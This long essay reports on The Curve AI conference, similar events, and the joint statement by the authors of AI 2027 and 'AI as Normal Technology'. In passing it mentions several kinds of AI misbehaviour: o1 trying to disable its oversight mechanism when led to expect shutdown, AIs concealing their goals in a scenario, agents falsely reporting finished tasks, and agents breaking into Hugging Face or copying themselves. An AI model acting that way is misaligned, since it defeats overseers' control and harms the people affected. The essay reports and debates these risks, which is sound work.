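The Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it, lets participants use what they hear but not reveal the speaker's identity or affiliation. Pariser reported that some sessions in 2025 were on the record and others were off the record. For 2026, the organisers advertised a separate Chatham House track and said they would post videos of some other sessions. Mowshowitz says the whole conference instead defaulted to the Rule, because AI had become "Serious Business" in both Washington and San Francisco, while Pariser says "much of" it did. Both can be right if the Rule applied unless a speaker waived it. Pariser names Toner and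 Steve Newman, for instance, and he offered to credit anyone else who wanted it.

The organisers want speakers to "go beyond their public positions", and some people clearly did. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory told him something that few employees would say about their employer under their own name. After hearing a rival laboratory's plan for keeping its AI under control, the friend said with some disappointment that it was basically the same as the plan at the friend's own laboratory. The friend added that all the laboratories had a plan for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one after that.

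But outsiders can't check a claim attributed only to "a friend who works at a major lab." They don't know which lab it is or whether the friend's job involves seeing such plans, and a congressional committee can't call an unnamed person to testify.

The Rule also makes it hard to assess the most newsworthy claim from the 2026 edition. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described a new push to consider limits on how smart a language model can be. *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of his column, adds that multiple speakers raised the idea in sessions under the Rule and offered few details of what a limit would involve. Newton found their apparent agreement newsworthy in itself. How much it matters depends on whether the speakers were laboratory executives, who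 would be limiting their own products, or campaigners who have wanted this for years, and the Rule prevents Newton from saying where they work.

Anonymity also makes concessions easy to take back. If an executive grants a point at The Curve and denies it to Congress a month later, people who heard both statements can't publicly point out the contradiction. Opponents may then have to argue the same point again the following year, which might explain some of the repetition that Mowshowitz complained about.

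The Rule doesn't release anyone from an employer's confidentiality agreement, either. An employee who reveals an unreleased result covered by one still breaks it, even if no listener repeats their name, and in a field this small colleagues might guess the source. Mowshowitz skipped the 2026 talks forecasting AI's future partly because he thought people who knew more than he did couldn't share what they knew. The Rule is therefore more useful for sharing opinions than facts, but arguments about timelines depend heavily on facts about models the public hasn't seen.

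Moderators could reduce this problem by writing down what both sides accepted and what they still disputed, then publishing it without names, which the Rule allows. Outsiders still couldn't hold anyone to a concession, but they would know how far the argument had progressed. At present, anyone who wants to follow the pacing debate has to rely on a guest's notes.

### Events built differently

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, tried a much shorter format on 5 November 2025. Its *AI Triad*, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought together three speakers from three camps. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute spoke as the accelerationist, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the "safetyist", and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute as the skeptic. Jonathan Zittrain, who moderated, was later listed as a speaker at The Curve in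 2026.

The center describes skeptics as people who reject stories of both salvation and doomsday, and who worry about how AI worsens existing inequalities. That is close to the kind of critic The Curve lacks, so in this respect Harvard's panel of three was better balanced than Berkeley's list of 88. However, the panel had only an hour, which is enough for three people to state their positions but hardly enough to find a crux. Assigning each speaker to a camp in advance may also make concessions harder, because a speaker who concedes a point seems to concede it for the whole camp.

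The Cerebral Valley AI Summit has a more commercial purpose. Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* (2026) advertises that attendees have raised nine-figure funding rounds through connections made there. The summit's best-known argument was about whether AI had "hit a wall", meaning that the models underlying most AI products would stop getting smarter. *Has AI Hit a Wall?* (Newcomer, 2024) bills this as a debate, but the opponents never faced each other, and Eric Newcomer and his two co-hosts were looking back on separate interviews from the November 2024 summit.

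Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opened the day by saying that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet data, seemed to have hit a wall. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks stressed how expensive the next generation of models would be to train. Dario Amodei of Anthropic closed the day by saying that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown.

A moderator with Wang and Amodei together on stage could have quickly found that they disagreed less than this suggests. Wang had also said that progress in AI as a whole had not hit a wall. The hosts later worked out that both men thought companies needed somewhat new methods and that models would keep improving, as the models then did. The hosts also suspected both men of "talking their books", or saying what suited their businesses.

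Cerebral Valley leaves a much better public record than The Curve. Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI* released every onstage conversation from the November 2026 summit. Anyone can see that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the concentration of AI in a few laboratories the industry's biggest risk, and that his new company, River AI, wants to sell businesses their own models.

Guests at the Progress Conference, which Crawford hosts, argue about which technology to build. Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* covers the 2024 edition. Its writer was impressed by the case for solar power and found the pro-nuclear faction "comparatively stuck in the past". A newer event, The Takeoff, took place in Washington in November 2026. Mowshowitz said in *AI #194* that he would give a talk there on keeping up with AI in limited time.

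The smallest comparable gathering was a Sunday picnic with no stage, described in Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). Dony Christie, a community organiser, held it in a park he chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a couple of dozen people came. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, said that safety was an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, disagreed strongly and called for a complete stop to advanced AI development. Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a fellowship in AI safety, wanted heavy regulation and liability for harms. All three thought the problem urgent and disagreed mainly about the remedy, much as people did in the pacing debate.

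| Event | Place | Who took part | Format | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve, 2026 | Berkeley | Selected guests from laboratories, government, advocacy and media | A weekend of sessions and conversation | Guests' accounts, often without names |
| AI Triad, 2025 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | One speaker for each of three camps | One-hour moderated discussion | Event page with speakers' names |
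| Cerebral Valley, 2026 | San Francisco | Founders and investors | One day of stage conversations and small groups | Videos of all 13 stage conversations |
| Progress Conference, 2024 | Berkeley | Supporters of technological progress | Talks and conversation | Attendees' essays |
| RAND's European exercises | Germany, the Netherlands, France | Senior officials | Two-turn crisis exercise | Research report |
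| Picnic, 2026 | San Francisco | Start-up and Big Tech staff, researchers, activists | Conversation on a blanket | Press report with names |

People speak most freely on the record when they gain from being quoted. Founders at Cerebral Valley are advertising their companies, and protesters want attention for their cause. An AI lab employee who doubts her employer's safety plan has much more to lose, and she would probably be less candid at The Curve if it published her remarks under her name.

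## What the authors of AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" agreed on

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", used their session at the October 2025 Curve to look for agreement. Less than six weeks later, they and four others published a list of eleven things they all believed. Most conversations at mixed conferences produce nothing that outsiders can check, so the list is unusually good evidence of what opponents can gain from meeting.

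### Two forecasts from April 2025

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*, a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI race. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, said that about a million people visited the scenario's web page in its first few weeks.

In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research, because automating its own research lets it advance faster than its rivals. Kokotajlo's team measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers with AI make as much progress in a week as they would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but it covers only progress from better algorithms, which the team estimate is about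 half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and by the end of that year its AIs are better than every human at every task. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AIs that have concealed their goals kill everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, it slows down and makes its AI obedient, which leaves a small committee of executives and officials with enormous power.

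Even in AI 2027, fast research eventually hits limits. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability normally halves every year. If research went 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements. They would make five to ten years of progress in 18 to 37 days, and then progress would level off. The team also warned that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than after it, and that events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than they described.

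Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor argue in the rival essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people then have to change how they work. Narayanan illustrated the last step in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators, but this didn't work well. It took them 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

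*AI as Normal Technology* also recommends treating AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They presented the paper as a worldview and didn't try to answer every argument for superintelligence. Narayanan told his Seoul audience that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" and that AI is as transformative as the industrial revolution. They expect the change to be large eventually, but they doubt that it will be fast or require emergency measures.

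### How the joint statement came about

The two sides had been arguing in public for months before The Curve. In June 2025 Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated for more than an hour on Bankless' technology podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). A month later Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Helen Toner runs, with Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. They tried to find near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't.

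Narayanan and Kapoor still didn't expect a compromise. In September they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*. Another is titled "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

At The Curve in October, Pariser heard both speakers agree that the size of coding tasks AI can complete alone might quadruple within a year. They also thought revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026, though Pariser's notes don't make clear whose revenue they meant. Both saw a big gap between progress in the lab and use in the outside world, but they disagreed about recursive self-improvement.

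Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published their list in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini had brought the group together and written the first draft, based on conversations with the others at The Curve, at CSET and elsewhere. The other authors then rewrote the draft until they were satisfied it represented their views.

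The statement drew on The Curve, but the group traces the discussion to the July workshop, where three of them had already made the main discovery. The conference gave Carlini more conversations to work from and two of the co-authors a public rehearsal, but the statement would probably exist without it. The written version omits the two numbers that Pariser heard on stage, which would have been among the easiest forecasts to check.

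### What they expect in the next few years

Much of the statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which Kapoor and colleagues define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. It must learn, adapt and work with other AIs at least as well as top humans. This is stricter than many definitions of AGI. They all think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

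That is the most substantive forecast in the statement, because it has a date and could turn out wrong. It also required Kokotajlo's side to disappoint readers who had taken the title *AI 2027* literally. Ten days after the statement appeared, the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, when they published it. Their medians, the years by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later. A median falls after the mode when a forecaster also gives a lot of weight to much later dates.

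| Forecaster | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

The two sides can agree on "probably not before 2029" and still disagree completely about 2040. Kokotajlo accepted the statement "only barely", and his median estimate was 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

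Other forecasts in the statement are hard to get wrong. The group think AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In a heading they call this likely, but for particular tests they claim only that it is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. They also agree that they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get distracted by the page, fail to book and then falsely report that it had finished. This forecast would not be wrong even if AI could book flights perfectly by then.

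The group also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will mostly move to another, and that when it speeds up one part of research, some other part will limit progress. Research will therefore accelerate, "but not dramatically so". This is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain triples its rate of algorithmic progress while its AI is still a worse judge of research than most of its scientists. A footnote reduces the conflict by adding that Kokotajlo's side think AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last stretch is slow. But this also weakens the agreement considerably, because the agreement was about the period before strong AGI.

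Both sides had written that AI before strong AGI would mostly function as a tool and wouldn't be able to work alone for long. Eight months later, hundreds of agents coordinated the Hugging Face break-in among themselves, which is a problem for both sides. "Mostly" and "long" leave some room, but the attack hardly fits the way either side had described a tool to its readers.

Both groups also think AI will be at least as important as the internet. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect something far more important to follow very quickly. Despite the word "normal" in their title, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work, while people keep the job of controlling it.

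### Agreements about things that may never happen

Both sets of authors agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. This follows almost entirely from the definition. People displaced by earlier machines moved to tasks that those machines couldn't do, but if an AI could learn new tasks better than any person, it would take over those tasks as well.

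Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This gives their opponents a test that Narayanan and Kapoor can't later dismiss as unfair, but it doesn't mean the two think strong AGI is any more likely. They also believe that nobody can finish building strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, so a company that announced it based on internal tests would not convince them.

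Both sides also think that a rapid, secret rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear that recursive self-improvement would set off an "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent one. Yet both sides want companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities, safety incidents, test results and the rules they try to instil in their models. They argue that this openness would help even without an explosion, so policymakers can accept the recommendation without deciding who is right.

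### The policies both sides support

The authors agree that alignment, the problem of making AI behave according to people's values and expectations, is unsolved. They expect AI systems to keep misbehaving in ways that tests often miss, and they advise people to treat every system as possibly misaligned, which means never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe if its goals turn out to be wrong.

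AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" both want the law to make the leading developers disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to test models during training and again at the end, and stronger legal protection for employees who report dangers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, provided nobody is "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

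These agreements are more useful than most of the forecasts because they don't depend on a date, but they are vague. The statement includes no penalties, no threshold for which models an auditor must inspect, and no way to choose between openness and security when the two conflict. It also doesn't mention slowing AI development, a main subject at The Curve a year later.

The two sides also support some of the same policies for different reasons. Both oppose letting current AI control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Kokotajlo's side sees this as a temporary rule that people might relax once someone has rigorously shown that an AI is safe. Narayanan told his Seoul audience that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether to keep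 the rule if safety research succeeded.

AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about what to do if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but that other controls can manage the effects of AI. Kokotajlo's side accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to stop working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### What they still dispute

The central dispute is whether the outside world will hold AI back. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarizes Narayanan's argument that an AI that books travel has to fail under real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

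In 2026, Narayanan made a related argument about software. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work even before AI. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made that third instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. To make it go 100 times as fast, AI would have to remove 99 percent of the time, including the time for judgement and checking.

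AI 2027 predicts that AI will do just that in AI research. In its scenario, by January 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. The AI is as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running, and it keeps improving. If AI can learn to choose experiments well, the slow human part of the work shrinks too.

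A reader who commented on the joint statement raised another objection to Narayanan's view. The reader argued that feedback may not be scarce, because the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of what people do online. The reader also asked whether an AI would need 10,000 examples to learn complicated travel bookings, or only ten. This is more useful than asking whether bottlenecks exist, which everyone accepts, because we could use the answer to work out how long they will last.

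The argument that bottlenecks will slow AI's impact is strongest in fields such as medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. It is weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can run its experiments on its own computers. Bottlenecks also do more to protect jobs than to prevent disasters, because an AI could break into servers and copy itself even if businesses may take decades to reorganise around AI.

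The two sides also disagree about whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. *AI as Normal Technology* says it is not, at least as people usually understand it, in a passage quoted by the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan gave his reasons in Seoul, starting with the example that nobody will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. He thinks a surprising number of other tasks have similar limits that people have nearly reached. On the remaining tasks, he argued, people are limited by their learning and their tools, so better AI makes them more capable too.

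The weather example shows that there is a limit to how well some tasks can be done, but that isn't enough to support his argument, because an AI could be terrible at predicting next year's rain and still be far better than people at hacking or designing weapons. His point about tools is stronger, because for years a person working with AI may well do better than an AI working alone. That advantage lasts only while the person contributes something the machine lacks, and the original dispute was about how long that will be.

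They also disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could beat people at a standard test of fixing software and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo's side accept a gap between test results and real work but think it is smaller, and they treat a few tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

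Narayanan's team has since measured both the accuracy and the reliability of AI agents. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might complete the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a business can use it for those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task on any day, which makes it nearly useless for automation. Benchmarks usually score the two agents the same. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team used just two benchmarks, and Narayanan has a view to defend, but the results are evidence for a gap that the two sides had mostly argued about in the abstract.

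### What each side has said since

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen pushed their median forecasts back by two to four years between April and November 2025. They attributed the change to events since publication and improvements to their forecasting model, and didn't mention their talks with Narayanan and Kapoor. Kokotajlo's team later compared the scenario with what had happened and found that AI was progressing about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. They also estimated that AI was giving AI research only 17 percent of the boost they had expected by then. The second number is worse for *AI 2027* because that boost drives everything in the scenario's second half.

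Both sides still hold their basic views. In June 2026 Kokotajlo and Kapoor appeared together on the podcast Hard Fork, whose producers described Kokotajlo as expecting an unprecedented acceleration "just around the corner" and Kapoor as expecting AI to spread like a normal technology. In August Kokotajlo talked to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario in which governments delay superintelligence. He explained that the scenario presents policy recommendations and is deliberately optimistic because it assumes that the government follows them. The title therefore doesn't mean that he has pushed his forecast back to 2040.

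Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026. They haven't shortened their timescale. Narayanan told the Seoul audience in July 2026 that the slowest stage, when organisations rebuild themselves around AI, takes decades and had not really begun even in software. He said the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI had come close to matching them almost a decade earlier. He and Kapoor also looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers, and found that every one was under financial pressure.

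According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan had earlier said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In Seoul he argued that this hadn't happened, or at least not where mistakes have serious consequences. He said that for now an agent could be any two of general-purpose, automated and fit for high-stakes work, but not all three.

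Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has changed more. In October 2025, Pariser understood the normal technologists to think it was remote. The joint statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting that their whole thesis would more likely be wrong "if RSI is achieved". By July 2026, Narayanan was calling RSI achievable in the laboratory and asking his audience to suppose that it arrived within a year. He argued that even then, neither superintelligence nor mass unemployment would automatically follow.

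Narayanan makes a reasonable distinction between two things "recursive self-improvement" could mean. The first is an AI trying thousands of small changes to its own design and keeping the ones that work, which he calls glorified trial and error of a kind that researchers automated long ago. The second is replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects the first to make AI faster and more efficient, since a computer can check such gains, but thinks the second is still very far away. The distinction also weakens the earlier admission, because if a company announces next year that its AI has built its own successor, Narayanan can now reply that it was only the first, less impressive kind.

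The two sides could prevent that argument by agreeing now on which kind would count. In the joint statement, they promised to keep working together on measures that would show early which future is coming. Narayanan's team has begun an experiment that might provide one. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have worked through but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer. The researchers, who have spent months on the problem, then judge the agents' work. If they kept finding it as good as their own, Narayanan would have difficulty calling it trial and error.

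## What participants say changed

Few guests at The Curve have signed anything as easy to check as the list by Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their co-authors. The rest of the evidence is essays, newsletter posts and short statements that guests wrote afterwards. Many of the 2025 statements appeared in a compilation by Second Thoughts, the organisers' newsletter, whose editors asked "a few of the 350 attendees" for their views and added bold type to the replies. Eight people contributed, about 2 percent of attendees, and none said the weekend was a waste of time. Guests who had been bored were probably less likely to be asked or to reply, but the editors did link to longer posts by Nathan Lambert and Timothy Lee, who disagreed with much of what they heard.

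Almost no guests wrote down their beliefs beforehand, which makes it harder to allow for a friendly sample. A guest who says she was surprised is comparing the weekend with her memory of what she expected. People who publish their opinions for a living are the exception, because anyone can look up what they used to think, but they are mostly the guests who report changing least.

### Casey Newton's quarrel with the skeptics

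Newton published his essay against AI skepticism in Platformer less than two weeks after the first edition ended, which makes it look as if a weekend among insiders had converted him. A critic in Disconnect more or less said so, suggesting that Newton, having been to a conference with a strong focus on AI safety, now wanted to show that he was "a true AI understander". The critic couldn't know Newton's motives, but had a better argument in Newton's record. In January 2024 Newton had said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto, because so much of what he wrote about it was irrelevant or about things that lost people money.

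Newton himself described a slower process. The year before, his readers had asked him to cover what AI was doing and skip the predictions, and he took this as an invitation to investigate whether generative AI was a genuine innovation. He kept a file of examples, such as software that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice and a bank that halved its customers' losses to scams. He said these examples, "more than anything else", persuaded him that AI would transform human life. He also pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to OpenAI's tests of o1, a model it launched that week. When testers led o1 to expect a shutdown, it tried in 5 percent of cases to disable the mechanism overseeing it.

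All of this evidence was available without going to Berkeley. Newton said he learned at the conference how far apart AI's external and internal critics were, along with unspecified "things" about the state of AI development. The weekend seems to have changed whom he wanted to argue with more than what he believed.

Marcus, his main target, replied the next day and agreed with a surprising amount of the essay. He wanted preparation for dangerous AI to start at once, even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about language models reaching their limits. He also called for a global treaty, noting that treaties tend to take a decade. He complained that Newton had linked him to the view that superintelligence may never come, even though he had told Newton by email that same day that "we will get to AGI". Newton's essay does concede this further down. Marcus also rejected the choice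 between AI that is fake and AI that is dangerous, since a system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and armies may choose targets with a system that makes things up.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf, a George Washington University professor who generally admires Newton's reporting, turned this into a distinction between two ways a technology can go wrong. Karpf pointed out that some technologies do harm because they work as intended on a much larger scale than anyone planned. Others don't work well, but institutions come to depend on them anyway.

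His example of a tool that didn't work is ShotSpotter, a network of sensors meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Police departments spent millions on it. In 2012 the *New York Times* covered the debate about whether it invaded people's privacy, which is a worry about a tool that works. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found ShotSpotter was wasting officers' time.

A weekend like Newton's could teach him a lot about AI that works too well, but very little about systems that institutions shouldn't have bought. An engineer at OpenAI may know what the next model can do, but people in hospitals and police forces are better placed to say whether they can rely on it. Newton's list of the people the conference was meant to bring together includes engineers, safety researchers, academics, nonprofit leaders and former officials, but not people from the institutions that buy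 AI.

Other replies were harsher, and Marcus gathered several of them in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. Edward Ongweso Jr., of the newsletter The Tech Bubble, objected that Newton's framework couldn't explain why so many people use generative AI or why employers are introducing it. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane accused Newton of spending the whole article attacking a straw man. Benjamin Riley argued in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism* that Newton was wrong about both who the skeptics are and what they believe.

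Newton answered his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, but according to Karpf, he still thought his two camps were a fair description. The conference was meant to get opponents talking, but Marcus then complained that Newton hadn't invited him, Birhane or Ongweso onto Hard Fork, the podcast where Newton and Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* had reported on the conference.

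AI progress over the next two years fit Newton's view better than his critics' views. Marcus had cited the small improvement from one Google model to the next as evidence of diminishing returns, but by July 2026 AI agents were good enough to break into Hugging Face. Marcus had also told Newton that generative AI might improve if developers added something besides more data and computing power. Developers did this by rewarding models in training for reaching right answers. None of this settles Karpf's worry about institutions that buy tools before the tools work.

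### Lambert, Lee and Pariser

Lambert, who promotes open models (AI that anyone can download and run), spent much of the 2025 edition arguing about timelines. He then wrote in Interconnects that "not much has changed" in his views, though repeating his arguments was refining them. He still thought it would take three to seven years to fully automate a research engineer's job. He was confident that there would be no singularity, by which he meant AI progress that keeps accelerating once people no longer hold it back. One of his reasons was that an AI replaces an engineer only when it does better alone than the engineer does with its help, and better tools keep raising that bar by making the engineer better too.

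Lambert's dinner with Ryan Greenblatt gave him a clearer statement of their disagreement. Greenblatt summarised Lambert's position as the view that better tools speed up research, but the difficulty of adding computing power slows it down, and the two roughly cancel out, so progress is linear rather than explosive. Lambert thought this left out the growing complexity of AI systems, which he also expects to slow progress. A reader commented on his post that if AI is especially good at tedious engineering, it should also handle complexity well, which would leave ideas and computing power as the limits.

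That is close to a crux. Nobody changed their mind at dinner, but readers can now watch whether laboratories whose AI does most of the engineering still find each new system harder to build than the last. Lambert has a good case if they do, and loses one of his main reasons for expecting a slowdown if they don't.

Lee, a reporter who had already rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, played Kokotajlo's tabletop exercise, heard Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and sat on a panel with Marcus. He reported no change of mind in his Understanding AI post. He left thinking that AI was impressive and likely to be profitable in the long run, but that human-level intelligence was not close.

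Lee had already concluded in 2024 that AI was helping to build its successors, after counting more than 30 places where Meta had used its Llama models to produce or filter data for training a new one. In 2025 he still thought so, and still expected companies to employ people to oversee the work for many years, perhaps permanently. That month he found himself "nodding along" to a podcast interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

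Lee also checked an MIT study that Marcus, a skeptic, had cited, in which 95 percent of companies that tried out AI got little or no return. He found that the figure applied to custom tools made for businesses, and that pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40 percent of the time. He thought the study fitted neither the view that AI is useless nor the view that it will soon replace office workers wholesale. A guest who checks a fellow panelist's evidence has gained something from the conference, even if his forecast hasn't changed.

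Three days of arguments made little difference to Lambert and Lee, who already knew most of them. Pariser changed his mind more, on a subject he knew less well. He wrote *The Filter Bubble* and helps run New_ Public, a nonprofit that works on online communities. During the 2025 edition he came to feel that researchers were wrong to concentrate on aligning each AI model. He expects billions of models with different goals to cooperate and fight, which would make them more like a society than a single mind. He argued that you can't make a society good by making each member good, because what counts as good depends on the situation and on what others do. He suspects that AI agents, like human societies, will also need teachers, police, markets and governments.

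Pariser admitted that he was applying "the frame I like" to a new field, so the conference may have given him material for a conclusion he was already likely to reach. But he tested the idea on people inside and outside AI safety and thought it held up. The Hugging Face break-in later gave it some support, because hundreds of agents working together caused the trouble. But all those agents belonged to one company, which could have trained or confined them better, so the incident gives little reason to worry less about individual models.

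### What guests came to think of one another

Participants write more warmly about meeting their opponents than about agreeing with them. Sabrina Ross, the Meta policy director, wrote in her statement for the compilation that she had realised "doomers" and "bloomers", her name for people who see a chance of extraordinary progress, often start from the same facts. She thinks they differ over pace, control and trust, but that many of their remedies overlap. For example, both want AI companies to be transparent, the doomers to catch dangerous behaviour early and the bloomers so that the public will trust AI and adopt it.

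Ross may well be right about the shared facts, but the camps argue mostly about pace and control. They may also agree less about transparency than they seem to. Companies like Ross's employer would have to publish their test results, and a company that does so to win trust will be tempted to leave out the damaging ones, which are the ones a safety researcher wants to see.

A volunteer who helped run the 2025 edition said he had thought policy staff were out of touch with AI, because policy proposals lag behind the technology. After meeting them, he decided that they were much better informed than he had expected and that the proposals lag for other reasons. Someone who learns this can ask officials what is stopping them from acting, instead of continuing to explain AI to them.

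Pariser came away with a higher opinion of Anthropic's staff, but not of the company's strategy. He found Jack Clark and his colleagues sincere and concerned. But he compared their plan, building dangerous AI to warn the world about it, to founding an oil company out of worry about the climate, then competing with Exxon while being open about the harm, in the hope that governments would regulate everyone. He doubted that a company could raise something like $100 billion and stay loyal to its mission, since that much money "generally gets what it wants".

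Pariser now believes that Anthropic's people mean what they say, so he can concentrate on whether their plan works. That is probably the best result a skeptic and a lab employee can expect from a weekend together. But a pleasant dinner with the people carrying out a plan also makes it harder to call the plan reckless. Pariser still did, but he doesn't depend on Anthropic for a job, a grant or a source.

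Zvi Mowshowitz gave the least favourable account, saying he got less out of his conversations in 2026 than he had the year before. Many were still informative, but he met people who still held old positions they "should have moved past". He advised using the norms at Lighthaven, where guests can walk away from an unrewarding conversation.

Mowshowitz expects doom, and he seems to judge whether other people are learning partly by whether they are coming to expect it too. By this standard, a well-informed skeptic who stays a skeptic has wasted his time. Washington's optimism surprised Mowshowitz, but when he writes about the technical arguments, he never mentions learning anything from a skeptic. If guests follow his advice and walk away, conversations between the people who disagree most will often be the first to end.

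### Alliances that might form

Some guests found allies among people they had expected to be opponents. Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that Bay Area safety researchers and people on the hard right at the 2025 conference both worried that AI might damage society so badly that companies should be very careful about releasing it. He called this "horseshoe theory", the idea that the far ends of politics are closer to each other than to the centre. He thought the two groups could form a coalition.

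The best-known guest from the right that year was Joe Allen of *War Room*. In a mostly joking statement, he called the conference "an incubator for ideological mutants" and claimed to have protected his brain with tinfoil. He admitted that something about the mood "made learning irresistible", but didn't say what he had learned. Pariser thought Allen was so well received because he spoke in a moral and spiritual tone that few others there used, which suggests that the safety researchers may have got more from him than he got from them.

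Clark's coalition also conflicts with the "grand bargain" between safety advocates and accelerationists that other speakers discussed the same weekend. One supporter wanted that bargain to unite the two camps against people who distrust technology, but Clark's coalition would ally safety advocates with some of those people. At a friendly conference, safety researchers can talk to both sides and easily put off choosing between them, but they could hardly ask Congress to override state AI laws for the accelerationists while seeking support from populists who dislike AI.

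Alexandra Givens, who had come to talk about privacy, found a narrower agreement that might be easier to act on. She hadn't expected so much common ground with leaders on the right and left. She reported that almost everyone was troubled by how much personal information an AI assistant will have once it can read its owner's email and calendar, and perhaps data from sensors in her home. They also understood that governments will try to obtain whatever data companies store. Participants widely agreed that the country had got internet privacy wrong.

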